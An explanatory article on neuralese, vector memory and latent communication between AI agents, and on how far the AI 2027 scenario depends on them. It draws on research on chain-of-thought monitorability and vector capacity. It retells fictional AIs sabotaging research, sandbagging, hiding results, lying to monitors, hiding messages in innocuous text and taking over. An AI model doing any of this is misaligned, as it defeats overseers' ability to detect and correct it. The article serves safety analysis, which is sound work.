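# Neuralese memory and latent communication between AI agents in takeoff forecasts

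## What are neuralese, vector memory and latent messages?

Neuralese is a name for vectors (long lists of numbers from inside a neural network) that are used in place of words. Today's language models do their long reasoning in written text, and when several of them work on a task together they usually communicate in text too, so people can read all of it. Some forecasts of rapid AI progress, including the scenario *AI 2027* (April 2025), describe AI systems that reason, remember and exchange messages in vectors instead, which would leave their overseers with much less to read. The reason to build such a system is to get around a bottleneck in how the standard language model design handles each word.

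### One token's path through a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suppose the text so far ends in "he drove to the bank". The model looks up "bank" in a table to get a vector called the token's embedding. This vector passes up through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that exchange vectors, calls each layer's output vector the token's hidden state at that layer. Researchers also call the running vector the residual stream. At the top of the stack, the model converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses the scores to pick the next one. It adds the new token to the end of the text and runs the stack again, starting from that token's embedding.

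The meaning of "bank" depends on the rest of the sentence, so the layers also have to bring in information from earlier tokens, which they do through attention. At every layer, the model computes two further vectors for each token, a key and a value. It compares a later token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into the later token's vector. The model stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. It processes all of a prompt's tokens in parallel to fill the cache, then generates new tokens one at a time and adds an entry for each.

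A later token can therefore draw on far more than the earlier words. Five hundred tokens further on, the model still has access to much of what it worked out internally about "bank". The catch is in which layers can reach what. Layer 10 computes its keys and values from the vectors that come out of layer 9, so a later token at layer 10 can use what the first nine layers made of "bank" and nothing that happened above them. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, state the rule exactly. When the model computes token *t* at layer *ℓ*, the earlier states within reach are

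$$\mathcal{R}(t,\ell) = \{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\}$$

which means every earlier token *t′*, but only at layers *ℓ′* lower than *ℓ*. The output of the top layer feeds no further layer, so it never enters the cache at all. The other states persist, but Wang and colleagues call them "depth-frozen": higher layers can use them and lower layers never can. Only one thing gets from the top of the stack back to the bottom, and that is the token the model has just picked.

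Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, give an example of a problem this may cause. They told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When they asked about footwear, the model treated the bank as a riverbank. But when they then asked whether Fred would find a cash machine at this bank, it answered that this was highly likely. Their explanation draws on measurements by Lepori and colleagues inside a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B. The vector for "bank" mixed both meanings in the shallow layers and resolved to the riverbank only in the deep layers. If this happens at the sixth layer, say, the first five layers of every later token work without the resolved meaning, and the cruder link between banks and cash machines can determine the answer. The mistake and the measurements come from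 different models, so this is only a plausible explanation of Gemini's mistake. Mozer and colleagues add that newer models are much less prone to this kind of mistake.

### Why models write their working down

An arithmetic problem makes the bottleneck easier to see. It starts with 9 and applies the same rule six times: if the number is even, halve it; if it is odd, multiply it by 3 and add 1. The results are 28, 14, 7, 22, 11 and 34. There is no obvious way to reach 34 except by working through the steps in order, because you need each number to know whether to halve or multiply next.

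Suppose a small transformer has eight layers and needs two of them for each step of the calculation. (Real models do not divide up their work so neatly.) By the top layer it has done four steps and reached 22, with two steps to go. At the next token, no layer can read that 22, because it came out of the top layer. The model can read the 7 that came out of layer 6, but only from layer 7 upwards, so it reaches 22 again. However many tokens go by, the calculation gets no further unless the model writes "22" down. The 22 then enters at the bottom as a token, and the two remaining steps need only four of the eight layers. Text that a model writes to itself like this, on the way to an answer, is its chain of thought.

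Long problems can force a model to write out intermediate results when each step needs the result of the one before. But a model can add a column of numbers without writing, by adding them in pairs in parallel, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. The number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the column's length. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that some problems that involve tracking a changing state can also be solved with logarithmic depth, though the proof shows only that a solution exists, and training may not find it.

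*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of operations it can carry out between one readable point and the next. For an ordinary transformer with *L* layers, vectors of *D* numbers and a text of *T* tokens, this depth grows at most as *L* × (log *T* + log *D*). The bound is therefore proportional to the number of layers and grows very slowly with the length of the text. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations at the longest text the model accepts. The reasoning a model can usefully do without writing may fall well short of this bound.

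Estimates of opaque serial depth depend heavily on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares a model that drafts a whole block of text and revises it over many passes with an ordinary model from the same family. The upper bound for the drafting model was 28.6 times as high as the ordinary model's if what passes between revisions was treated as unreadable, and 1.1 times as high if it was treated as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule that developers can apply before training. Roughly, a token counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating human material, and if nobody has since added vectors or invented symbols to the output or retrained the model to use its tokens as a code for its internal states. By this rule, an ordinary chain of thought counts as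 readable even when later training has made it hard to follow, which makes the measure simpler but less realistic.

Safety researchers value the bottleneck because it puts a model's reasoning where people can see it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a transformer has to think out loud on hard enough tasks, so an overseer can read its reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later formalised this argument. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer architectures with this property, all else being equal, until other ways of looking inside a model give as much insight. A long calculation has to pass through the written tokens, but there is no guarantee that they describe it faithfully or in full.

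### Text between agents and between tasks

Text is also the default when models work together. Liu describes the usual arrangement, in which each agent is a separate call to a language model with its own instructions. A planner proposes a strategy, a critic replies, and a coder edits the plan, all in text. The sender has to produce its message token by token, and the receiver has to process it from its own first layer up. This is true even when both are copies of the same model and the receiver is recomputing states much like those the sender just computed. The extra work leaves a record that developers can read and use for debugging and audits.

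A model does not ordinarily carry its KV cache into an unrelated task, so an agent that needs to remember something writes a note and reads it back later. *AI 2027* compares this to a person taking notes on paper.

### Three replacements for text

Forecasts that speak of neuralese have up to three changes in mind, one for each of these uses of text.

Latent recurrence replaces the chain of thought. The model feeds a vector from a late layer back into an early one, so in the puzzle above, the state behind "22" could return to the bottom of the stack without being written as a token. The model uses this channel to pass information to itself as it reasons. The method is attractive because a vector can hold far more information than a token.

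Vector memory replaces written notes. A model stores information between steps or tasks as vectors, or as weights that change quickly, and the same model uses it later. In *AI 2027*, a fictional system called Agent-3 has a long-term memory stored as a bundle of vectors instead of the text its predecessors used.

Latent messages replace the text that agents send each other. One agent passes hidden states or part of its KV cache to another, which uses them directly in its own computation. If the receiver gets the full cache, it can continue as though it had read everything the sender read.

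Some memory banks in *AI 2027* serve all the agents that a company uses, or all those in one type of job. Agents can read what others store in a shared bank, so it carries messages as well as memories, whether or not anyone designed it for that.

A system can have any one of these without the others. Wang and colleagues' model feeds its top hidden state back at every step but still produces ordinary text, and two such models could communicate only in text. Latent messages do not require recurrence, because an ordinary transformer already produces a KV cache that it can pass to another agent, and both agents can still write out their reasoning. An agent that reasons and sends messages in English could still save vectors from one task and load them in the next. The engineering does not require recurrence and memory to arrive together, although *AI 2027* presents them as a single breakthrough.

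The three also have different effects on opaque serial depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that a chain of thought made of unreadable vectors multiplies the depth by the number of steps in the chain. For a model with an unreadable memory, they cannot calculate any upper limit from the model's size and the length of its text, because the model can fetch an item, work on it and put it back any number of times. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, warns in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) that agents could use latent messages to pass each other worrying amounts of information through shared parts of the KV cache while raising the depth only a little. It therefore wants companies to disclose, besides the depth, whether their agents communicate in vectors, whether shared memories consist of vectors, and whether agents receive parts of one another's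 caches.

### Where the word comes from

*Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) introduced the word "neuralese" for the message vectors that cooperating agents learn to exchange, for example when two simulated cars that cannot see each other have to cross the same intersection. The agents also carried a memory vector from one step to the next, but "neuralese" referred only to the messages.

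Usage has since shifted towards recurrence. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains the word as reasoning that models do "in their heads", and a forum post of September 2026, *What is neuralese?*, explicitly limits it to the loop in which a model feeds its output back into itself. The narrower sense can mislead. After reports that month that OpenAI's Astra model uses a form of recurrence, the company replied that Astra is not a neuralese model, citing evidence about the depth of its computation. That reply leaves open whether Astra's agents keep memories or send messages in vectors.

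## What does AI 2027 predict, and which events in its story depend on it?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses its AI systems to build better ones until they far surpass people at all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication they thought 2027 was the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They also warn that the story is much less well grounded after 2026, because AI systems then begin to speed up AI research and change the trends they were extrapolating. Neuralese appears in March 2027, within this less certain period.

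### Agent-3 and its memory banks

By then OpenBrain has thousands of copies of a system called Agent-2 working as automated researchers, and they help it make two breakthroughs. The first is iterated distillation and amplification, in which the company lets a model use far more computation than usual on a problem, then trains the next model to reach the same answers directly. The second is "neuralese recurrence and memory", and a system called Agent-3 combines the two.

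*AI 2027* estimates that Agent-3's recurrence could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token. Some of its vector memory banks are temporary and serve a single task with many steps, while others are shared by all the agents of one person, company or type of job, such as programming. OpenBrain's researchers used to get a good idea of a model's thinking by reading its chain of thought. With Agent-3, they have to ask the model for a translation or study the vectors with interpretability tools (methods for working out what a network is computing from its internal activity), which are still quite limited.

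Overseers can still test Agent-3 without reading its vectors, by wiping its memory. In April, an overseer gives Agent-3 an experiment to analyse, wipes its memory, then sets the same problem again as an abstract puzzle with no connection to any larger goal. If the answers differ, the overseer reports the difference to a human.

Oversight gets harder in September with Agent-4, which starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more training. OpenBrain's staff can barely follow the research by now, so they rely on Agent-3 to check Agent-4's work. But Agent-4's neuralese becomes as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people. A more ordinary problem is that Agent-4 is much more capable than its monitor and knows how to look good to it.

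### Why 2027?

As far as Kokotajlo and his co-authors knew in April 2025, no leading company had put neuralese into its best models. They guessed that the gains were too small to justify slower training. A model that feeds vectors back to itself has to learn from a text one token at a time, while an ordinary model can learn from all the tokens at once. This slows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text, and the part of post-training in which it imitates sample answers. For the rest of post-training, they conjectured that neuralese offered limited gains with the techniques of the time, partly because post-training was a small part of training. They expected that by April 2027 techniques would improve and post-training would make up a larger share of training, making the trade-off much better.

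This argument applies only to recurrence, and *AI 2027* makes no comparable argument for shared memory banks. It doesn't estimate the cost of training agents to use one, and the only advantage it mentions over text notes is that vectors are more compressed and higher-dimensional. The case for vector memory is therefore much weaker than the case for recurrence, although the shared bank has the larger role in the plot.

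Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought much of the story could still happen without neuralese, and suggested two substitutes. Companies might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and hard for people to follow. Or they might routinely train models' English chains of thought to look nice, and the models would become good at passing each other messages that seem harmless to a monitor.

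*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post, borrows a test from the researcher Fabien Roger for whether a model reasons the way today's models do. One of its two conditions is that the model never carries out more than 100,000 heavy serial operations without the information passing through a format that people can understand, such as tokens. The text doesn't have to be faithful, so a model that writes pleasant English with a hidden meaning meets this condition, while one that thinks in a language nobody can follow fails it. The overseers of the model that passes may be no better off, so an AI company could truthfully say that its models reason in text and still be in roughly OpenBrain's position.

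Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that the first AI systems to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English. They say this would make misalignment (goals other than the ones the developer intended) much easier to notice, and their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

### The race and the slowdown

OpenBrain catches Agent-4 before the story splits. Agent-4 has come to care about succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats the company's rules as an annoying constraint. It is also secretly sabotaging research that might expose it. Agent-3 finds that copies of Agent-4 do better on some alignment tasks when random noise is added to the copies, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do the work badly. OpenBrain has also trained probes to detect signs of bad behaviour in a network's internal activity, and they suggest that Agent-4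 often thinks about deception and AI takeover when its work gives it no reason to.

But the probes also give false alarms, the evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. After a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo, the government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with the company. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and quick fixes remove the warning signs. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By November, a global memory bank links 400,000 copies of Agent-5 into what *AI 2027* calls a "near-perfect hive mind". Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to politicians and generals. In 2029, a joint successor replaces Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

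The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario, wrote the slowdown ending second, to show how people might keep control. In this ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory bank. Half a million copies lose their "telepathic" communication and have to write to each other in English on Slack, an office messaging service. Weaker models are fast enough to read all the messages. Many copies have to invent new lies to keep up the old ones, and the alignment team collects these lies to train a lie detector.

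The team then isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, and asks each one the same questions about its past research on interpretability. They all give the same simple excuse, that the techniques are too complicated for people to understand. The questioners, who are experts in the field, press for details. The isolated copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another. With the lie detector's help, the team works out that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and has been hiding its results so that it could use them to give its own goals to the next system. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

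The replacement, Safer-1, thinks in English. AI 2027 explains in a note that OpenBrain builds it on Agent-2's older pretraining and removes both the recurrence and the vector memory. The company also adds paraphrasers, which reword the model's text so that it is hard to hide a code in it. For large tasks, it has separate copies make, explain and carry out the plans. Safer-1 is also misaligned, because its training environment is largely unchanged. But people can generally follow its thinking, so they would soon notice a plot and can see how its goals have gone wrong. They try many training methods and check the results in the chain of thought. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which has the goals they wanted.

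The return to text ends with Safer-3, which has a more advanced design similar to Agent-4's. People can't read its thoughts, but Safer-2 can. *AI 2027* doesn't explain why Safer-2 succeeds when Agent-3 had failed with Agent-4. Perhaps Safer-2 has the interpretability methods that Agent-4 was hiding. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a response on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts only the race ending as realistic and criticizes the "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending.

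### What giving up neuralese costs OpenBrain

Moving from Agent-4 to Safer-1 slows OpenBrain's AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that Agent-4 speeds up research 70x and Safer-1 only 20x, meaning that with Safer-1 OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in 20 weeks without AI systems.

Both numbers are guesses. AI 2027 calls an earlier figure, the 4x multiplier for Agent-3 in March, an "uncertain best guess". In another note, it describes its multipliers above about 25x, including Agent-4's, as "highly uncertain estimates".

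Even at face value, the drop from 70x to 20x is a poor measure of how much neuralese contributes, because Safer-1 also has older pretraining than Agent-4, and the paraphrasers and the division of labour between copies probably slow it down further. Other multipliers in the story suggest a smaller effect. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress without neuralese. In March, Agent-3 has neuralese, the new distillation method and superhuman coding ability, but the multiplier rises only to 4x. It reaches 10x in June, half the 20x that Safer-1 later reaches using plain English.

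Safer-2 gives a better estimate of how much giving up neuralese slows OpenBrain. Its architecture is similar to Safer-1's, so it too reasons in text, and by January 2028 it roughly matches Agent-4 as of the previous October. On these numbers, the delay is about three months. OpenBrain recovers that quickly partly because the government shuts down rival American projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world total from 20% to 50%. The delay is still serious because the Chinese project is two months behind, and OpenBrain does lose its lead.

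### Which events need vectors?

The table groups the main events by the minimum each would require. "Unread text" means text that overseers don't read, can't follow or wrongly think is harmless.

| Event in the story | What it needs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-3 outperforms the best human coders | Neither | The forecast rests on trends in coding ability |
| Agent-4 acquires the wrong goals | Neither | Safer-1 is misaligned without neuralese |
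| Agent-4 hides its plans | Unread text | It has several other ways to hide them |
| Noise tests and probes expose Agent-4 | Neither | Both work on the network itself |
| The evidence leaves the committee split 6–4 | Unread text | Readable plans would have been stronger evidence |
| Locking the bank ends "telepathy" | A latent channel | The copies were sharing vectors |
| Isolated copies contradict one another | Neither | Cutting off a text channel would do the same |
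| Agent-5's copies work as a hive mind | Probably a latent channel | Text would be a slow way to share so much |
| Agent-5 gains power and its successor takes over | Neither | Agent-5 works mainly through politics and industry |

The start of the takeoff depends little on neuralese. *AI 2027* bases its date for superhuman coding on the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, which had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months since. It then adjusts for the gap between test tasks and real work. Continuing the trend may require a breakthrough, but the forecast doesn't require that breakthrough to be neuralese.

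The misalignment also has a separate cause. OpenBrain rewards its models for succeeding at difficult tasks and can check their honesty only in a fairly narrow domain, so elsewhere they learn to look honest. Safer-1 is close to a controlled test of this, since OpenBrain removes the neuralese but keeps most of the training environment, and the model is again misaligned.

It is harder to say whether Agent-4's concealment depends on neuralese. In AI 2027, Agent-4 does most of its work on Agent-5 in plain sight, because research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research on making it loyal to the company. Agent-4 can hide the rest by writing obscurely, or by hacking the servers it runs on and changing what people see. It may also be able to hide some of the work in its neuralese vectors, but that is only one of several options.

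There is also far too much reasoning to check. In another example, OpenBrain spends 1% of its computing power on monitoring, using a monitor that needs a tenth as much computing power as Agent-4. It can then cover a tenth of Agent-4's forward passes (single runs through the layers), so most of the reasoning would go unchecked even if all of it were in English. The messages that copies of Agent-4 write to each other are easier to monitor, and in the slowdown ending the weaker models read all of Slack.

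Being able to read an AI's work isn't always enough, either. In the race ending, weaker AI systems can read most of Agent-4's research, and they flag some of its lies as suspicious. The alignment team sends urgent memos, but OpenBrain ignores them despite having plenty of readable evidence by then.

Readable reasoning could have made the most difference at the committee's vote. *AI 2027* mentions a real case in which OpenAI researchers caught a model cheating its grading system, partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its chain of thought. A similar line from Agent-4 would have been much harder to dismiss than an alarm from a probe, and two changed votes were enough to reverse the decision. But the text would have helped only if it reflected Agent-4's actual reasoning. If Agent-4 had learned to plot in harmless-looking English, the committee would have had the same circumstantial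 evidence.

The events that do need vectors are the locking of the shared memory bank and the hive mind that relies on it. Locking the bank is a turning point because it forces the copies to switch from a channel nobody can read to one that weak models can read. If the copies had been writing in English all along, the committee could only have ordered closer reading. The story doesn't specify that Agent-5's global bank, which the hive mind uses, holds vectors, but Agent-3's banks did. Copies could share a text database instead, though each would have to write out what it had learned and read what the others had written. The takeover may not need a hive mind, however. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their plot would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

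One of those co-authors, Alexander, gives neuralese a larger role in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), where he speaks only for himself and describes AI communication as pivotal. In his summary, the AIs in the bad ending think in neuralese and send each other vectors, which "dooms alignment". In the good ending, companies accept weaker models that stick with English, and use systems too limited to plot, such as GPT-4, to read everything. This simplifies the story quite a bit, since Agent-4 uses neuralese in both endings until the vote, and the good ending returns to an unreadable design with Safer-3. Alexander also allows that the technology behind neuralese might provide equally limited models that can interpret it, so companies could try monitoring again. In that case, the danger would come from messages nobody can check, whatever their format.

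### A forecast that stays with text

Kokotajlo predicted the rise of chain of thought in a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In *AI 2027*, the leading company moves beyond chain of thought. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, instead predicts that at the end of 2027 language models will still use a text-based chain of thought, people will still do much of AI research, and nothing particularly scary will have happened.

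Much like *AI 2027*, Lunt argues that information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, and that chain of thought is a "hack" that makes up for some of the missing recurrence. Lunt compares the model to a person who has to stop every ten seconds, write down one word and then forget everything else about the problem. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because a transformer keeps much of its earlier work in the KV cache. Lunt agrees that neuralese would help, but thinks a model would still lose information at each step unless the vectors were about as large as its entire internal state. Recurrent models are also hard to train and expensive to run. Lunt therefore expects language models to plateau until developers change the architecture, which won't be simple.

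Lunt could be right about text but wrong about the plateau. Safer-1, for example, reasons in English and still speeds up research 20x. A company could also adopt recurrence without setting off a takeoff.

Lunt also examined how *AI 2027* arrives at its takeoff speed, though without reading all 193 pages of supporting research. One step is going from an AI that matches the best human coders to one that matches the best human researchers. Assuming people did the work alone, the forecasters put a 15% chance on this step taking no extra time, 25% on two years and 60% on five years. They then shortened the result to allow for help from AI. Lunt calls this guesswork and says they never derive a length of time from a technical requirement such as building a neuralese memory. If that is right, they could take neuralese out of the story without changing their takeoff estimates.

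## How much more can vectors carry than text?

The claim in *AI 2027* that neuralese could carry over 1,000 times as much information as a token comes from a short calculation. Recording one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes at most log₂(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about the size of one number in the 16-bit formats many models use. A hidden state consists of thousands of such numbers. With 4,096 of them, as in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B, it takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or about 3,900 times as much as the token.

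The calculation covers only the route from the top of the stack back to the bottom and leaves out the KV cache. It also compares one vector with one token, but as Liu points out, a text message can have many tokens. *StateBridge* (2026), a paper on passing hidden states between agents, puts the limit for 64 tokens of text at about 1,101 bits. The limit reaches 65,536 bits, the size of the vector, at about 3,900 tokens.

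### Why 65,536 bits is only a ceiling

To use all 65,536 bits, a sender would need to set each one freely and the receiver would need to respond differently to every possible pattern, neither of which is realistic. Some of the numbers in a hidden state rise and fall together, so they carry overlapping information. Rounding errors make the smallest differences unreliable. The receiver can also use a distinction only if it learned to do so in training.

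Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text*, express the capacity of *m* vectors as

$$C = m \, d_{\text{eff}} \log_2 B$$

where *d*<sub>eff</sub> is the number of coordinates that vary usefully and *B* is the number of values that the receiver can tell apart in each. Suppose that a quarter of the 4,096 coordinates vary independently and that each has 16 distinguishable values. The capacity is then 1,024 × 4 = 4,096 bits, about 250 times a token's maximum instead of 3,900. These inputs are invented, and even this formula assumes that every combination of values can occur. What a message conveys in practice also depends on how well the sender encodes it.

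### Cramming a book passage into one vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text a model can recover from one vector in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. They froze the model's weights, put a single adjustable vector in front of each text, and tuned that vector until the model could use it to predict the text token by token. They tried 50 passages from books at each length and counted a length as a success if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly.

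Llama-3.1-8B could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a book passage from one vector, compared with 512 for Llama-3.2-1B and 80 for Pythia-160M. With random words, Llama-3.1-8B's limit fell to 792 tokens, because the model can predict much of ordinary prose by itself and needs the vector only for the rest. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty the vector removed. The results were similar for both kinds of text, at about 4,870 bits for the books and 4,540 for the random words.

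So the vector's measured capacity was about 7% of its 65,536-bit maximum. Whether this supports the factor of 1,000 depends on the unit. The vector held about 290 times a token's theoretical maximum of 16.6 bits. But it held over 1,500 tokens of ordinary prose, because each of those tokens carried only about 3 bits that the model couldn't have predicted.

Kuratov and colleagues had shown the model the correct preceding text before each prediction. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) instead let the model continue from its own output, so a wrong token near the start could ruin everything after it. Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy at 1,568 tokens fell from 99.96% to 40%. The researchers then lengthened each text one token at a time until they could no longer get a perfect reconstruction. The longest perfectly reconstructed texts still averaged 1,438 tokens, so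 most of the capacity remained under this stricter test.

However, the model could do little with these vectors except recite the text, and adding a vector to the prompt evidently made it worse at using that text. Tarasov and colleagues placed a crammed vector in front of the text it encoded and gave Llama-3.1-8B a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues. Its accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, where guessing would score 25%. On an exam-style test that required a written answer, accuracy fell to almost zero, though a random vector did little harm.

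How much text a vector can carry also depends on the size of the model reading it. When Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, down to its first layer and briefly retrained it, it could recover 119 tokens from a vector. With eight layers it recovered 625, and with all 36 it recovered 774.

It would also be impractical for agents to run a separate search for every message, so they need an encoder that produces the vector in a single pass. Kuratov and colleagues put the usual limit for such encoders at about 10 tokens per vector if the text must be fully recoverable. That figure is a better guide than 1,568 to what agents could do in 2025, although the gap between the two suggests that encoders could improve a lot.

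### New information or saved work?

A KV cache is far larger than the text it comes from, but it may contain no additional information. In *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?*, Zhang (2026) points out that for a fixed model, the text determines the cache. A receiver running the same model can therefore rebuild the cache by reading the text. Zhang checked this with a small model, which produced the same 24 tokens from a saved cache as from rereading the document.

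A sender's cache can still give the receiver new information if the receiver hasn't seen everything the sender has. Suppose an agent reads a 50,000-token report and then writes a 200-token summary. The cache entries for the summary contain traces of the report that the receiver could not reconstruct from the 200 tokens alone. But the cache cannot contain more information than the report and the sender's other text, however many bits it occupies.

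The same reasoning applies to latent recurrence. In the arithmetic puzzle from the first section, the vector behind 22 adds no information that wasn't in the question. It helps by saving computation, which a comparison of bits doesn't measure.

### The size of a message

Feeding a vector back inside one model means moving about 8 KiB per step (a KiB is 1,024 bytes), which is trivial. Messages between agents can be much larger. *EfficientAgent* (2026), a study of how servers store agents' caches, gives the standard formula for the size of a KV cache. Take a model with 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, each token needs

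$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. The table shows what this means for a message of 1,000 tokens. The two link speeds come from Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack*, and the times count bandwidth alone.

| What the sender passes on | Size | Wi-Fi at 300 Mbit/s | GPU link at 450 GB/s |
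|---|---|---|---|
| Token numbers | About 2 KB | 0.06 ms | 0.000005 ms |
| One hidden state per token | 7.8 MiB | 0.2 s | 0.02 ms |
| Full KV cache | 125 MiB | 3.5 s | 0.3 ms |

The full cache is about 60,000 times as large as the token numbers. This difference matters a great deal over an ordinary network but hardly at all between chips in one server. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026) warns that conventional transformers may need specialised high-speed links to move their caches between clusters. Zhang calculates that sending the 557 MB cache of a 3,774-token document at ordinary cloud prices costs about 2.6 times as much as the reading it saves.

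Agents also tend to have long contexts. In a set of coding sessions described in *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026), the median context was 66,700 tokens, with 1,100 new tokens per turn. At 128 KiB per token, an agent would have to send 8.7 GB to hand over the whole context. If the receiver already had the earlier part, the agent would only have to send about 140 MB for the new tokens.

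*AI 2027* describes 200,000 copies of Agent-3 at work. If each copy added the cache of one 1,000-token note to a shared memory bank, the bank would grow by 26 TB, compared with about 0.4 GB for the same notes in text. If each copy added a single hidden state instead, the bank would grow by 1.6 GB. The scenario doesn't specify which kind of vector the banks hold, and agents could compress their caches before sharing them. But to use all the full notes, a copy would have to attend to 200 million tokens' worth of entries, so it would need a way to choose among them.

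### What the agents save in return

Reading a message is much faster than writing one, because only writing has to be done one token at a time. *When the KV Cache Is Slower Than the GPU* (Ibrahim, 2026) studied a production system in which a server with eight GPUs read about 52,000 tokens per second. At that speed, re-reading a 1,000-token message takes about a fiftieth of a second.

Fetching a cache can easily take longer than that. Ibrahim's rule is that, leaving aside fixed delays, loading beats re-reading only if

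$$B > sR$$

where *B* is the bandwidth, *s* is the size of the cache per token and *R* is the number of tokens the model can read per second. The model in question, GLM-5.3, has a compact cache of 48.4 KB per token, so it needed 2.53 GB/s. The store that held the caches was slower, and a 16,000-token prompt took 0.88 seconds to load against 0.31 seconds to read again. Even after Ibrahim raised the bandwidth to 10.76 GB/s, a fixed delay of about a third of a second meant that loading couldn't win for prompts shorter than about 17,000 tokens. A model with a 128 KiB cache and the same reading speed would need 6.8 GB/s.

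The result can be reversed when both models are on the same server. *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families* (2026) reports that converting one model's cache for a larger or smaller model in the same family was faster than having the second model process the text, at every length from 64 to 32,768 tokens. Those times exclude the last step, delivering the converted cache to the program that runs the second model.

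Latent communication usually saves more time on writing than on reading. Rossi and colleagues found that three agents running Qwen3-8B took a median of 73 seconds to read their sources and write one message each. An agent that passes on states it computed while reading can skip the writing. But if it writes out a long chain of thought and then sends the cache of that text, it saves only the receiver's reading time.

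### Comparing whole tasks

Rossi and colleagues propose to choose the message format with the lowest cost that still meets a target for quality:

$$\min J \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{E} \leq \delta$$

Here *J* is the measured resource use, such as the median time to finish a task on given hardware, *ℰ* is the expected error on the task, and *δ* is the most error the user will accept. Bits per step matter here only through their effect on *J* and *ℰ*.

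Their experiment shows why this is a better comparison. Three agents each read at least 40,000 tokens of Wikipedia and sent their findings to a fourth, which answered a question. In the text version, they wrote reports. In the other version, called CacheBack, each sender used the question to select the most relevant positions in what it had read and sent one vector for each. With Qwen3-8B, when the senders kept a quarter of the positions, the median time per task fell from 612 to 192 seconds and accuracy rose.

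Sending more positions did not reliably improve accuracy. With Ministral 3 14B, an open model from Mistral, sending every position took 1,041 seconds and gave 44% accuracy, while sending one in 32 took 193 seconds and gave 59%. Google's Gemma 4 12B was slightly more accurate with every position (62%) than with a quarter of them (59%), but took nearly twice as long.

Most of the vectors didn't contain more information than text, either. Each sender generated 40 vectors by latent recurrence, but the rest stood for tokens in the source, and the receiver could have rebuilt those exactly from their token numbers. Sending the numbers instead would have made the messages about 75 times smaller. Rossi and colleagues didn't do this because it would have saved only about 54 millionths of a second on their fast links. Much of the time saved came from quoting the source instead of writing about it.

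Text reports can also be made faster. When Gemma's senders wrote their reports with a smaller model from the same family, the median time fell from 603 to 138 seconds, at about the same accuracy (53% against 52%). That was faster than any of the vector settings for Gemma, although several of those were more accurate. A company that wanted faster agents would have to compare vectors with reports from a smaller model as well as with reports from its largest one.

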